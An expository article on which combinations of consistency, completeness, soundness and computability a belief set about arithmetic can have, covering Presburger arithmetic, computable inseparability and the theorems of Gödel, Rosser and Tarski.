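# Consistent, computable and complete belief sets for an agent that decides arithmetic

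## Belief sets, arithmetic and the demands made on them

Arithmetic is the study of the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on under addition and multiplication. An agent that reasons about them, whether a person or a program, accepts some sentences of arithmetic, rejects others and has no view yet on the rest. Its *belief set* is the set of sentences it accepts, which changes as the agent computes. Ideally, the set would be free of contradiction, settle every sentence, contain only truths, and be simple enough for a program to determine which sentences it contains.

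Mathematicians once hoped to get all this from a good list of axioms. In the 1920s David Hilbert set out to prove that the axioms in use lead to no contradiction and decide every sentence in their field. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* recounts how Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems ended that project. Researchers in logic, computability theory and logical uncertainty have since studied what an agent can still have. Logical uncertainty concerns degrees of belief in mathematical sentences that the agent has not yet proved or refuted.

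### The language and its intended model

The language of arithmetic has few symbols: 0, the letter s for "the number after", +, ×, =, variables, brackets, and signs for "not", "if ... then" and "every". "And", "or", "some" and "less than" are abbreviations for combinations of these. The number 3 is written s(s(s(0))). There is no symbol for "prime", but a formula can say that x is not 1 and that, whenever y × z = x, either y or z is 1. A *sentence* is a formula in which an "every" or a "some" governs each variable, so that it makes a definite claim.

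Whether the claim is true depends on what its variables range over. They are meant to range over the natural numbers, with ordinary addition and multiplication. Logicians call this structure the *standard model*, and the set of all sentences true in it is *true arithmetic*. The same symbols could also be read as describing a single object that is its own successor, and different sentences would then be true.

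*Peano arithmetic*, or PA, is the usual list of axioms for the standard model. Two of them govern s: 0 is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors. Two more define addition (x + 0 = x, and x + s(y) = s(x + y)), and two define multiplication (x × 0 = 0, and x × s(y) = (x × y) + x). For example, 1 + 1 = 2 follows from the addition axioms in two steps: s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0) = s(s(0)). The remaining axioms are the induction axioms, one for each formula: if 0 has the property that the formula expresses, and s(x) has it whenever x does, then every number has it. There are infinitely many of these, but a program can recognise them all by their shape.

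A much weaker theory called Q replaces induction with one axiom, that every number except 0 is the successor of some number. Its seven axioms are enough for any calculation with particular numbers, but they prove few general laws.

### Sentences and proofs as numbers

Gödel observed that sentences are finite strings of symbols, so numbers can represent them. The textbook's version of his scheme gives each symbol a code: 1 for 0, 2 for s, 3 for +, 4 for ×, 5 for = and so on. The string "0 = 0" has the codes 1, 5, 1. Using these as exponents on the first three primes gives 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Factoring 2430 recovers the string, because a number has only one factorisation into primes. A proof is a finite list of sentences, so it can be coded the same way, with the sentences' numbers as exponents. The resulting numbers are enormous, but nobody has to write them out.

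Checking a proof is mechanical. Given two numbers n and m, a program can decode n as a list of lines and m as a sentence, then test whether each line is an axiom of PA or follows from earlier lines, and whether the last line is the sentence. The language of arithmetic has a formula for every relation that a program can test, so "some number codes a PA proof of this sentence" is a sentence of arithmetic. So is Con(PA), which states that no number codes a PA proof of a contradiction. The runs of computer programs are also finite records and can be coded the same way. An agent with opinions about arithmetic therefore has opinions about proofs and programs, possibly including the program that generates its own beliefs.

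### Properties of belief sets

Six terms recur throughout the subject.

| Term | A belief set has the property when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | no contradiction follows from it | the theorems of PA |
| Complete | for every sentence, it contains that sentence or its negation | true arithmetic |
| Sound | it contains only sentences true of the ordinary natural numbers | the theorems of PA |
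| Computable | a program answers every question about membership correctly and always halts | the true equations between sums of particular numbers, such as 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Computably enumerable | a program, which may run forever, lists exactly its members | the theorems of PA, which a search through all proofs will list |
| Limit-computable | a program's yes-or-no guess about each item changes only finitely often and ends correct, with no signal that the last change has come | the true sentences of the form "program p halts and program q never does" |

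The last example shows how limit-computability works. The program runs p and q side by side and begins with the guess "no". If p halts while q is still running, the guess becomes "yes". If q halts later, the guess returns to "no" and stays there. The guess changes at most twice, but while it is "yes", no observer can tell whether it will change again. Every computably enumerable set is limit-computable by a simpler rule, in which the program guesses "no" until the item appears on the list and "yes" from then on.

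Computability requires a single program that correctly answers infinitely many questions. For any one sentence, either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it ever stops.

Logicians also use "complete" and "sound" in a second sense, to describe proof systems. A proof system is complete if it can derive every logically valid sentence (one that is true under all readings of its symbols) and sound if it derives only those. The standard proof system of first-order logic is complete in this sense, but that does not make PA complete in the sense of the table.

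A sound belief set is always consistent, since a sentence and its negation are never both true. But a consistent set can be unsound, even if it is complete. For example, an agent might have "all things are equal" as its only axiom. This axiom allows only one object, so every equation holds, and "every" and "some" make no difference. The agent can decide any sentence by deleting those words, marking each equation "true" and working out the result. Its belief set is consistent, complete and computable, but it contains 0 = 1, and both 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5.

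Requiring the agent to accept the theorems of PA rules this case out, since PA refutes 0 = 1. But a complete and consistent belief set that contains these theorems can still include false sentences. PA neither proves nor refutes some sentences, and for each of these the agent can add the sentence or its negation without contradiction, though one of the two is false. A *completion of PA* is any complete and consistent set that contains all of PA's theorems, whether or not its other members are true.

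An agent that leaves questions open can still be uncomputable. Suppose it accepts "program p halts" whenever that is true, and accepts nothing else. A program that decided membership in its belief set would solve the halting problem. The belief set of an agent that accepts exactly the logically valid sentences is also undecidable. This agent accepts "0 = 0" but has no view on "all things are equal", which is true under some interpretations and false under others. Alonzo Church proved that no program decides which sentences are valid. One proof joins the seven axioms of Q into a single sentence and forms the conditional "if those axioms hold, then p halts". This conditional is valid exactly when p halts, because a run that ends is a finite calculation that Q can verify. Church's theorem also means that no program can decide, for every finite list of beliefs, whether the list is consistent,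 because a sentence is valid exactly when its negation is inconsistent.

### Sorting sentences by their quantifiers

Some sentences are harder to settle than others, and the *arithmetical hierarchy* sorts them by their pattern of "some number" and "every number". Phrases with a limit, such as "some number below 1000", don't count towards the pattern, because a program can try all the cases.

A *Σ1 sentence* states that some number passes a computable test. The standard example is "This program halts", where the number codes a complete run of the program. Testing each number in turn will eventually confirm a Σ1 sentence if it is true, but will go on forever if it is false.

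A *Π1 sentence* states that every number passes a computable test, as in "this program never halts". Con(PA) is a Π1 sentence, and so is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, because a program can test any given even number by trying the primes below it. One counterexample would refute the conjecture, and computers have found none up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but checking numbers one by one cannot prove it. Leonhard Euler called it "a completely certain theorem, although I cannot prove it" in a reply to Goldbach, quoted in *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture* (Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh, 2026). That preprint, from November 2026, announces a proof. Other work from the same month still treats the question as open, and *Random Chowla and Goldbach Conjectures* (2026) places it "far beyond the reach of current methods". The Riemann hypothesis,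 which is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, was a famous open problem until November 2026, when a mathematician working with AI proved it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* gives an account for general readers.

A *Π2 sentence* has the form "for every number there is some number such that ...", followed by a computable test. One example is the twin prime conjecture, that for every m there is a prime p larger than m such that p + 2 is also prime. A finite search for such pairs cannot settle the conjecture, because finding more pairs does not prove that they go on forever, and a long stretch without any does not prove that they have stopped. The negation, that beyond some number there are no more pairs, is a *Σ2 sentence*. In general, a Σn sentence has n alternating blocks of "some" and "every", starting with "some", and a Πn sentence has n such blocks starting with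 "every".

The twin prime conjecture is also open. *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions* (2026) derives its results on Goldbach's conjecture and prime pairs from unproved hypotheses, and Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, judges that current sieve methods are far from picking out pairs of primes directly. But closely related Π2 sentences have been proved. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 70,000,000 apart, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 lowered the figure to 186, according to 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！北大数学07级苏炜杰：很震撼* (2026), a Chinese news report. So a sentence's level describes the kind of search it involves but does not measure how hard a proof is to find.

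The hierarchy also grades sets. Emil Post showed that Σ1 formulas define exactly the computably enumerable sets, and that the sets definable in both Σ1 and Π1 form are exactly the computable ones, as Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) explain in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. One level up, the sets definable in both Σ2 and Π2 form, called Δ2, are the limit-computable ones. The levels therefore give a measure of how far an uncomputable belief set is from being computable. The paper applies this measure to probabilities over sentences, with computability as the ideal and low levels as the next best thing. It starts from Hilary Putnam's requirement that a theory of inductive reasoning should be a possible design for a learning machine.

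### Beliefs at a stage and beliefs in the limit

An agent that updates has two kinds of belief set. The first is B(t), the set of sentences it accepts after t steps of computation. The second is its *limit* belief set, which contains each sentence that belongs to B(t) for all t from some point on.

An agent's beliefs at a given step can differ from its limit set in both computability and consistency. Suppose an agent accepts the axioms of Q and also accepts "p never halts" for every program p that it has not yet seen halt. A program can work out what this agent accepts at any given step. In the limit the agent is right about every program, so its limit set is not computable, or else the halting problem would be solvable. Its early beliefs are inconsistent. If some program halts after a million steps, then at step ten the agent accepts both that this program never halts and axioms that prove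 it does, and it needs a million steps to find the contradiction.

Consistency at every stage does imply consistency in the limit. If the limit set were inconsistent, a contradiction would follow from finitely many of its sentences. From some stage on, the agent would believe all of these sentences together, so every later stage would be inconsistent too.

Belief sets that are complete at every stage can have an incomplete limit. Suppose an agent accepts the twin prime conjecture each time it finds a new pair of twin primes and switches to the negation one step later. If there are finitely many pairs, it settles on the negation, which is then correct. If there are infinitely many, it switches forever, and its limit set contains neither the conjecture nor the negation. Better rules exist for particular cases, but no program's guesses settle on the right answer for every Π2 sentence.

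### The demands

An ideal belief set would meet five demands:

- it contains the theorems of PA;
- it is consistent;
- it is complete;
- it is computable;
- it is sound.

No belief set meets all the demands, since the first four already conflict. Each of the following sections, up to the final comparison, considers an agent that drops or weakens at least one demand. The belief set can be computably enumerable or limit-computable instead of computable. Soundness can be required for only part of the hierarchy. For example, a *Σ1-sound* agent may hold false beliefs, but it never accepts that a program halts when the program runs forever. Some agents also replace plain acceptance with a probability for each sentence.

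## An agent that lists what it can prove

An agent can meet four of the five demands at once if it gives up multiplication. *Presburger arithmetic* is PA without the symbol × and the axioms that use it. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that these axioms prove or refute every sentence of the smaller language, and that a program can determine which. The agent can believe, for example, that every number is even or odd, and that every number from 8 upwards is a sum of 3s and 5s. Its belief set is consistent, complete, computable and sound. It has no beliefs about primes, because the language cannot express primality.

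### Arithmetic without multiplication

Presburger's method, *quantifier elimination*, removes the words "some" and "every" from a sentence one at a time, each time replacing the formula with an equivalent one. The new formulas may use "less than" and, for any fixed number k, "k divides x". Addition is enough to define both. For example, 2 divides x when some y satisfies y + y = x.

Take the formula "some y satisfies x < y + y < z". It is true when an even number lies strictly between x and z. If any even number does, then the first even number above x does, and that is either x + 1 or x + 2. So the formula is equivalent to this one, which no longer mentions y:

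(2 divides x + 1, and x + 1 < z) or (2 divides x + 2, and x + 2 < z).

Consider the sentence "for every x, some y satisfies x < y + y < x + 3". The only numbers between x and x + 3 are x + 1 and x + 2, so a suitable y exists exactly when "2 divides x + 1 or 2 divides x + 2" holds. Whether this holds depends only on the remainder when x is divided by 2, so it is enough to check x = 0 and x = 1. It holds for both, so the sentence is true. If x + 3 is changed to x + 2, only "2 divides x + 1" remains, which fails for x = 0, so the new sentence is false. In general, the least y that meets a list of inequalities and divisibility conditions, if there is one, lies within a fixed distance of 0 or of one of the lower bounds, so a finite list of candidates can replace the quantifier. Once every quantifier has been replaced, only claims about particular numbers remain, such as "2 divides 7". The axioms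 prove that each replacement is correct, so they prove or refute every sentence.

This takes a long time in the worst case. Derek Oppen showed in 1978 that 2^(2^(2^(pn))) steps are enough for a sentence of length n, where p is a constant (cited in *One-Parametric Presburger Arithmetic has Quantifier Elimination*, 2025). Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin had already proved that every decision procedure needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentences, for some constant c. Much of this time comes from switching between "some" and "every" within a sentence. According to *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and the Weak EXP Hierarchy* (2014), a fixed limit on the number of switches removes roughly one exponential from the running time. An agent with a deadline would therefore leave many of these sentences undecided, even though its program would eventually settle each one.

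Presburger arithmetic is tractable in this sense because addition can define so little. *An efficient quantifier elimination procedure for Presburger arithmetic* (2024) recalls that every formula with one free variable defines an eventually periodic set, meaning that beyond some point, membership repeats with a fixed period. The gaps between successive squares keep growing, so no such formula defines the set of squares. With multiplication, the formula "some y satisfies y × y = x" defines it.

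### What multiplication adds

Multiplication also lets formulas describe computations. A run of a program is a finite sequence of states, and Gödel found a way to store any finite sequence of numbers in two numbers, c and d. Entry i of the sequence, counting from 0, is the remainder when c is divided by 1 + (i + 1) × d. For example, c = 1521 and d = 6 store the sequence 2, 0, 1, because these are the remainders when 1521 is divided by 7, 13 and 19. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that a suitable pair exists for every finite sequence.

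A formula with + and × can therefore state that c and d store a sequence that starts in a program's initial state, moves from each entry to the next by the program's rules, and ends in a halting state. The stronger MRDP theorem, named for Yuri Matiyasevich, Julia Robinson, Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam, states that for every program there is a polynomial equation that has a solution in the natural numbers exactly when the program halts.

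Suppose an agent works from the axioms of PA and goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Whenever a number codes a proof in PA, the agent accepts the proof's last line. After any finite number of steps it has finitely many beliefs, and in the limit it believes exactly the theorems of PA. This limit set is sound, consistent and computably enumerable, but it is neither computable nor complete. Adding a computable set of further axioms cannot make it computable or complete while keeping it consistent.

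### Two sets that no program separates

A program's code is a number, so the program can take its own code as input. Let A be the set of programs that output 1 on their own code, and B the set of programs that output 0 on theirs. The two sets are disjoint, and both are computably enumerable, because we can run every program on its own code in parallel and list those that output 1 or 0. They are also *computably inseparable*, meaning that no program that always halts answers "yes" for every member of A and "no" for every member of B, regardless of its answers for other programs.

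Suppose that a program s did this. Let f be the program that runs s on its input, then outputs 0 if s returns "yes" and 1 if s returns "no". Let c be the code of f. If s returns "yes" on c, then f outputs 0 on its own code, so c is in B and s should have returned "no". If s returns "no" on c, then f outputs 1 on its own code, so c is in A and s should have returned "yes". Both cases contradict the assumption about s.

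The next step is to write a formula W(x) that PA proves for members of A and refutes for members of B:

*W(x): some number t codes a run of program x on its own code that ends with output 1, and no number u ≤ t codes a run of x on its own code that ends with output 0.*

Suppose n is in A. Then some number t codes a run ending in 1, and none of the numbers 0, 1, ..., t codes a run ending in 0. Checking this takes finitely many calculations, and PA proves the result of each, so PA proves W(n).

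Suppose instead that n is in B. Then some number u codes a run ending in 0, and no number below u codes a run ending in 1. PA proves this too, and it also proves that every t is either below u or at least u. If t is below u, it does not code a run ending in 1. If t is at least u, then u is a number no greater than t that codes a run ending in 0. PA therefore proves that no t satisfies the condition in W(n), so it refutes W(n).

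The condition on u is J. Barkley Rosser's device of comparing witnesses. It is unnecessary in PA for this pair of sets, because PA can prove by induction that no program gives two different outputs on one input. But the comparison also works in the weak theory Q, which lacks induction, and for any two disjoint computably enumerable sets, including pairs that PA cannot prove disjoint. Kirst and Peters (2023) give a computer-checked proof for Q in *Gödel's Theorem Without Tears*.

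Suppose a program decides membership in some completion C of PA. Given n, we can use it to check whether C contains W(n). If n is in A, then C contains W(n), because C contains every theorem. If n is in B, then C contains the negation of W(n) and, being consistent, does not contain W(n). This procedure always halts and separates A from B, which no program can do. So no completion of PA is computable.

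The argument did not use the completeness of C, so it applies to any set that contains every theorem of PA and no sentence that PA refutes. This means a computable agent cannot separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, even if it may answer arbitrarily about the rest. An agent that keeps PA and consistency has to give up computability, even if it leaves some sentences undecided.

If an agent's belief set is consistent, computably enumerable and contains the theorems of PA, then it is incomplete. Suppose it were complete. The agent could then decide whether a sentence belongs to the set by listing the set's members until the sentence or its negation appears. One of them must appear because the set is complete, and only one can because it is consistent. The set would therefore be computable, which is impossible.

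The proof also yields a sentence that such an agent never settles. Let f be a program that, on input n, searches the agent's list and outputs 0 if W(n) appears and 1 if its negation appears. Let c be the code of f. If W(c) appeared, f would output 0 on its own code, so c would be in B and PA would refute W(c). If the negation appeared, f would output 1, so c would be in A and PA would prove W(c). Either way the agent would be inconsistent, so neither sentence ever appears. Therefore f runs forever on c, W(c) is false, and the agent never accepts the negation of W(c), even though it is true.

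The missing truth is a Π1 sentence. More generally, no sound, computably enumerable extension of PA proves every true Π1 sentence (Salehi 2019, *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness*). Even Q proves every true Σ1 sentence, so no missing truth can be lower in the arithmetical hierarchy. The agent eventually accepts "p halts" for every program p that halts, but fails to accept "p never halts" for some programs that don't halt.

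Waiting does not reveal which sentences the agent will never list, because there is no computable limit on how long it may take to reach a theorem of a given length. If there were, a program could wait that long, check whether the sentence had appeared, and so decide whether PA proves it.

Stephen Kleene published this proof around 1950. It is less famous than Gödel's, but *Godel's Incompleteness Phenomenon* (2012) argues that Rosser's version of incompleteness and the existence of an inseparable pair are equivalent. The proof is short. Kirst and Peters needed about 200 lines of code for the abstract argument and about 2,500 more to apply it to Q, with the help of existing libraries. By their count, Russell O'Connor's 2005 proof along Gödel's lines took almost 44,000 lines.

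### Gödel's sentence and Rosser's improvement

Gödel's 1931 proof predates the theory of computability. It rests on a construction now called the *diagonal lemma*: for every formula F(x) there is a sentence G such that PA proves "G if and only if F holds of the code of G".

G is built from the formula H(x), which means "F holds of the code of the sentence that results from putting the number x into the formula with code x". Let h be the code of H, and let G be H(h). Then G means that F holds of the code of the sentence that results from putting h into the formula with code h. That formula is H, so the resulting sentence is H(h), which is G. The substitution is a calculation, so PA can carry it out and prove that G is true if and only if F holds of G's code. *Incompleteness*, a chapter of *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, compares this to applying an English predicate to its own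 quotation, as in "'is English' is English".

Let T be a theory that contains PA and has axioms that a program can recognise. Then "some number codes a proof in T of the sentence with code x" can be written as a formula of arithmetic. Applying the lemma to the negation of this formula gives *Gödel's sentence*, a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "T does not prove G".

Suppose that T proves G. Some number codes the proof, and T proves that it does, so T proves "T proves G". By the equivalence, T also proves the negation of G, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

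Consistency alone is not enough to show that T does not refute G. If T is consistent but refutes G, it proves that some number codes a proof of G, although no such proof exists. T also proves of each number 0, 1, 2 and so on that it does not code one. No contradiction follows, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of these denials. Gödel called a theory *ω-inconsistent* if it proves that a number with some property exists but also proves of each particular number that it lacks the property, and he assumed that T was not ω-inconsistent. Soundness would be enough, since a sound theory is ω-consistent. Σ1-soundness, which is weaker than ω-consistency, would also be enough, because "some number codes a proof of G" is a false Σ1 sentence.

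The simplest proofs from the halting problem have the same difficulty. One of them uses a program that searches for a proof in T that the program itself never halts. A consistent T contains no such proof, so the program runs forever. But *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows how to extend any consistent, computably enumerable theory containing Q to another consistent theory that wrongly proves that its own version of the program halts, and so decides the sentence.

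In 1936 Rosser changed the sentence to remove the extra assumption, so that T need only be consistent. *Rosser's sentence* R is equivalent in T to "for every proof of R, some proof of the negation of R has a smaller code".

- Suppose that T proves R, and let n code the proof. No number codes a proof of the negation, and T can check this for every number below n. So T proves that n codes a proof of R with no smaller proof of the negation, and this refutes R.
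- Suppose that T refutes R, and let m code the refutation. No number codes a proof of R, and T can check this for every number up to m. So T proves that any proof of R has a code larger than m, and that m codes a smaller proof of the negation. But this is what R states, so T proves R.

Both cases contradict the consistency of T, so T leaves R undecided. Rosser's version requires T to prove a little more about the ordering of the numbers, which is why Popescu and Traytel, in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, call it "quite demanding". PA and even Q prove enough.

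Gödel's and Rosser's sentences are artificial, but PA also leaves some ordinary mathematics unsettled. For example, PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which states that the following process always ends at 0. The starting number is written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 by 3 and subtracts 1. The next rewrites the result in base 3, replaces every 3 by 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 4, the process takes more than 10^100,000,000 steps, so an agent that only watched the numbers would have little reason to expect it to end.

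### The second incompleteness theorem

Gödel's second theorem gives another sentence that the agent cannot prove but might particularly want to. Let Con(T) be the sentence "no number codes a proof of a contradiction in T". If T is consistent, contains PA and has axioms that a program can recognise, then T does not prove Con(T).

The idea is to carry out the first half of Gödel's argument inside T. Write □A for "T proves A" as a sentence of arithmetic, and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 ≠ 0. The proof needs three facts, known as the *derivability conditions*:

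- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves "if □(A → B) and □A, then □B".
- T proves "if □A, then □□A".

Each of the following lines is a theorem of T:

1. G → (□G → ⊥), from the choice of G.
2. □G → □(□G → ⊥), from line 1 by the first two conditions.
3. □G → (□□G → □⊥), from line 2 by the second condition.
4. □G → □⊥, from line 3 by the third condition.

Line 4 means that if T is consistent, then T does not prove G. So T proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T does not do. Most of the work is in proving the third condition, which *The Unprovability of Consistency*, the next chapter of the textbook, estimates takes about a dozen pages.

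Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, proved both theorems in the proof assistant Lean, working entirely within arithmetic. Their hypotheses show what each result requires of T:

| Sentence | T does not prove it if T is | T does not refute it if T is |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's sentence G | consistent | Σ1-sound |
| Rosser's sentence R | consistent | consistent |
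| Con(T) | consistent | Σ1-sound |

An agent can be consistent without being Σ1-sound. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), an agent can add the negation of Con(PA) to PA without contradiction. It then believes that a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed, and it keeps this belief no matter how long the search fails to find one. It also proves that its own axioms are inconsistent, although they are in fact consistent.

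An agent would gain little reassurance from proving its own consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorem matters more because it rules out Hilbert's plan to prove strong theories consistent in much weaker ones. If a theory cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker part of it can prove the whole theory consistent.

The result depends on how the agent expresses consistency. Suppose it counts a proof only if no proof of the negation has a smaller code. If T is consistent, this rule excludes no proofs. But T can now prove that no proof of ⊥ counts. The negation of ⊥ has a proof with some code k, so a proof of ⊥ would count only if its code were no larger than k, and T can prove case by case that none of those numbers codes a proof of ⊥. The second theorem does not apply because this notion of proof, due to Rosser, fails at least one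 of the derivability conditions.

### Adding the missing sentence

An agent could accept Con(PA) as a new axiom. The new theory is sound if PA is, and it settles a question that PA left open. But its proofs can use the new axiom, so "provable in the new theory" is a different formula from "provable in PA", and the new theory has its own Gödel sentence and consistency statement, neither of which it can prove. Adding the new consistency statement leads to a third theory with the same problem. The agent could accept all the statements in this sequence at once, or even continue into the transfinite, but as long as the theory is sound and a program can list its axioms, some true arithmetical sentence remains unprovable.

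An agent also cannot avoid incompleteness by choosing axioms that a program can list but not recognise. William Craig showed how to replace such axioms with ones that a program can recognise. His method replaces the k-th axiom on the list with the conjunction of k copies of it. To test a candidate, a program counts the copies and checks whether the repeated sentence is at that position on the original list. Because the new axioms prove the same theorems, the original axioms are incomplete too.

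A program can find a sentence that the agent leaves undecided. The theorems of PA and the sentences it refutes are *effectively inseparable*, as defined in *There are no minimal effectively inseparable theories* (2022). This means that a fixed procedure can take any two programs that list disjoint sets, one containing all the theorems and the other all the refutable sentences, and produce a sentence that neither program lists. An agent could apply this procedure to its own beliefs and accept the resulting sentence, but the procedure would then find another sentence missing from the new list.

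New axioms can still help an agent that has limited time. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved that adding any unprovable sentence to a theory like PA makes the proofs of some theorems that were already provable much shorter. In the version that Saitou and Noguchi checked, the code of the shortest proof can fall below the logarithm of its previous value, or shrink at any other computable rate. So an agent that accepts Con(PA) can reach some of PA's theorems far sooner.

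Adding a thousand axioms to PA, however, does not change the pattern of open questions, provided the result is consistent. We can group the sentences that a theory proves equivalent and order the groups by provable implication. Saitou and Noguchi also checked that the resulting structures are isomorphic for any two consistent theories that contain a modest part of PA and have recognisable axioms. Whenever one group is strictly stronger than another, a third lies between them.

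Logicians call a theory *essentially undecidable* if it is consistent and no consistent extension of it is computable. PA and Q both have this property. Pure logic is undecidable, but not essentially undecidable. An agent that starts from pure logic can reach a computable and complete belief set by adopting a false axiom such as "all things are equal". If the agent starts from PA, no added axioms, true or false, will let it do this without making it inconsistent.

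A theory is *essentially incomplete* if every consistent, computably enumerable extension of it is incomplete. Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson proved that a computably enumerable theory has this property exactly when it is essentially undecidable, as *Essential Hereditary Undecidability* (2022) recounts. One direction follows from the argument about watching the list, which shows that a consistent, computably enumerable extension would be computable if it were complete. For the other, suppose that a theory has a computable, consistent extension U. A program can go through all sentences in order and accept each one unless U, together with the sentences accepted so far, refutes it. The program can check this because each check amounts to deciding whether one particular sentence belongs to U. The accepted sentences form a complete, consistent and computable extension of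 the theory.

No such U exists for PA, so a program cannot carry out these steps. The steps still define a completion of PA when PA takes the place of U, but deciding whether to accept each sentence requires knowing whether a search for a refutation will ever succeed.

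## An agent that believes exactly the truths of arithmetic

An agent whose answers need not be computable could accept a sentence exactly when it is true of the natural numbers. Its belief set would then be true arithmetic, which is complete, sound and therefore consistent, and includes the theorems of PA. No other set is both complete and sound, because a complete set contains each sentence or its negation, and a sound set can contain only the true one.

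The agent's belief set is not computable, since no completion of PA is. Many uncomputable sets can still be defined by a formula of arithmetic, such as the set of programs that halt. But Alfred Tarski's theorem of 1933 shows that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true arithmetic sentences.

### Tarski's theorem

A formula F(x) *defines* a set of sentences if F holds of their codes and of no other numbers. Suppose a formula True(x) defined true arithmetic. The diagonal lemma, applied to the negation of True(x), gives a sentence L that is true if and only if True does not hold of L's code. If L is true, then True holds of its code, so L is false. If L is false, then True does not hold of its code, so L is true. Both cases are contradictory, so no formula defines true arithmetic.

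L would be a formal version of the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". Gödel's sentence is built the same way, with provability in place of truth, but it doesn't lead to a contradiction, because a sentence can be true and unprovable.

The diagonal lemma has a reputation for looking like a trick, and Salehi (2020), in *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma*, reviews two proofs of Tarski's theorem that avoid it. One uses Berry's paradox. Only finitely many formulas have fewer than k symbols, so there is a smallest number that none of them defines. If truth were definable, a formula could express "the smallest number that no formula with fewer than k symbols defines", and for a suitable k this formula would itself have fewer than k symbols. It would then define a number that no formula that short can define, which is a contradiction.

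The other proof uses a fast-growing function F. For each x, consider every formula A(u, z) with a code up to x. Whenever some z satisfies A(x, z), take the least one, and let F(x) be larger than all of these. If a formula of arithmetic defines a function f, then F(x) exceeds f(x) once x reaches the formula's code, because f(x) is then one of these least numbers. If truth were definable, F would be definable too, so F(x) would exceed itself for large enough x, which is impossible. An agent that has true arithmetic can calculate F by looking up whether a suitable z exists and, if one does, trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds the least.

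### Beyond every finite number of limits

Undefinability is a much stronger property than uncomputability. A limit-computable set comes from guesses that settle as a program runs. An agent could go further and take a limit of limits, where its guess about x depends on two numbers, s and t. For each s, the guess settles as t grows, and these settled answers themselves settle as s grows.

Two limits are enough to decide the twin prime conjecture. For a given s, the agent guesses "no" until it finds a pair of twin primes above s, and "yes" from then on, so its answer settles on "yes" exactly when such a pair exists. The settled answer is "yes" for every s if there are infinitely many pairs, and "no" from some s onwards if there are finitely many. The same method works for every Π2 sentence, which no single limit can do.

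But a formula can describe this procedure: there is an s₀ such that for every s > s₀ there is a t₀ such that for every t > t₀ the guess is "yes". Adding more limits only makes the formula longer, so every set that an agent can reach with finitely many nested limits is definable in arithmetic. True arithmetic is not definable in arithmetic, so an agent can't reach it this way.

The halting problem gives another way to measure how far arithmetical truth is from being computable. A machine that can look up whether any ordinary program halts can decide every Σ1 and Π1 sentence, but it cannot decide which machines of its own kind halt. A machine that can look up the answers to this second halting problem can decide every Σ2 and Π2 sentence, but it cannot decide the third halting problem, which is about machines of its own kind, and so on. The machine that can look up the answers to the nth halting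 problem decides every sentence with up to n alternating blocks of quantifiers, but not every sentence with n + 1.

True arithmetic is harder than each of these stages, so no single stage can decide every sentence of arithmetic. For each n, "This machine halts when it has the answers to the n-th halting problem" is a sentence of arithmetic, so an agent with true arithmetic can look up its truth value. Every sentence has a finite number of quantifier blocks, so some stage can decide it. True arithmetic is therefore exactly as hard as all the finite stages together.

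### Truth one level at a time

For any fixed n, arithmetic can define truth for its Σn sentences, although it cannot define truth for all its sentences. At the bottom level, every quantifier has a limit, as in "some number below 1000", so a program can test any sentence, and arithmetic therefore has a formula for truth at this level.

A Σ1 sentence puts "some number k" in front of a bottom-level formula, and is defined as true when replacing the variable with some number gives a true bottom-level sentence. (Several "some" quantifiers in a row can be combined into one, because a single number can code several.) The definition for Π1 sentences is the same, with "every" in place of "some". A Σ2 sentence puts "some number k" in front of a Π1 formula, so it is true when some number gives a true Π1 sentence. Each step adds one quantifier to the definition, and the formula for Σn truth is a Σn formula.

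These formulas do not combine into a definition of truth. The condition "for some n, x is a Σn sentence and the n-th formula holds of x" is not itself a formula of arithmetic, because the n-th formula has at least n quantifiers and any single formula has a fixed number. Quantifiers in arithmetic range over numbers, not over an infinite list of ever longer formulas.

The liar construction produces no contradiction at a fixed level. Applied to the formula for Σn truth, it gives a Πn sentence equivalent to "I am not a true Σn sentence". This is true because it is a Πn sentence and the formula covers only Σn sentences. The same construction shows that no Σn formula can define truth for Πn sentences. If one did, its negation would be a Πn formula, and the diagonal lemma would give a Πn sentence that was true exactly when it was not true. The levels of the hierarchy are therefore distinct.

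### Gödel and Tarski as one result

If a program lists an agent's beliefs, and those beliefs are sound and include PA, then there is some true Π1 sentence the agent does not believe. Salehi generalises this by showing that, for every n ≥ 1, no sound Σn-definable extension of PA contains every true Πn sentence.

The proof is Gödel's, with a stronger notion of provability. If a Σn formula defines the theory T, then a Σn formula can also express "T proves x". The diagonal lemma gives a Πn sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, then G would be false and T would be unsound. So T does not prove G, and G is a true Πn sentence missing from T.

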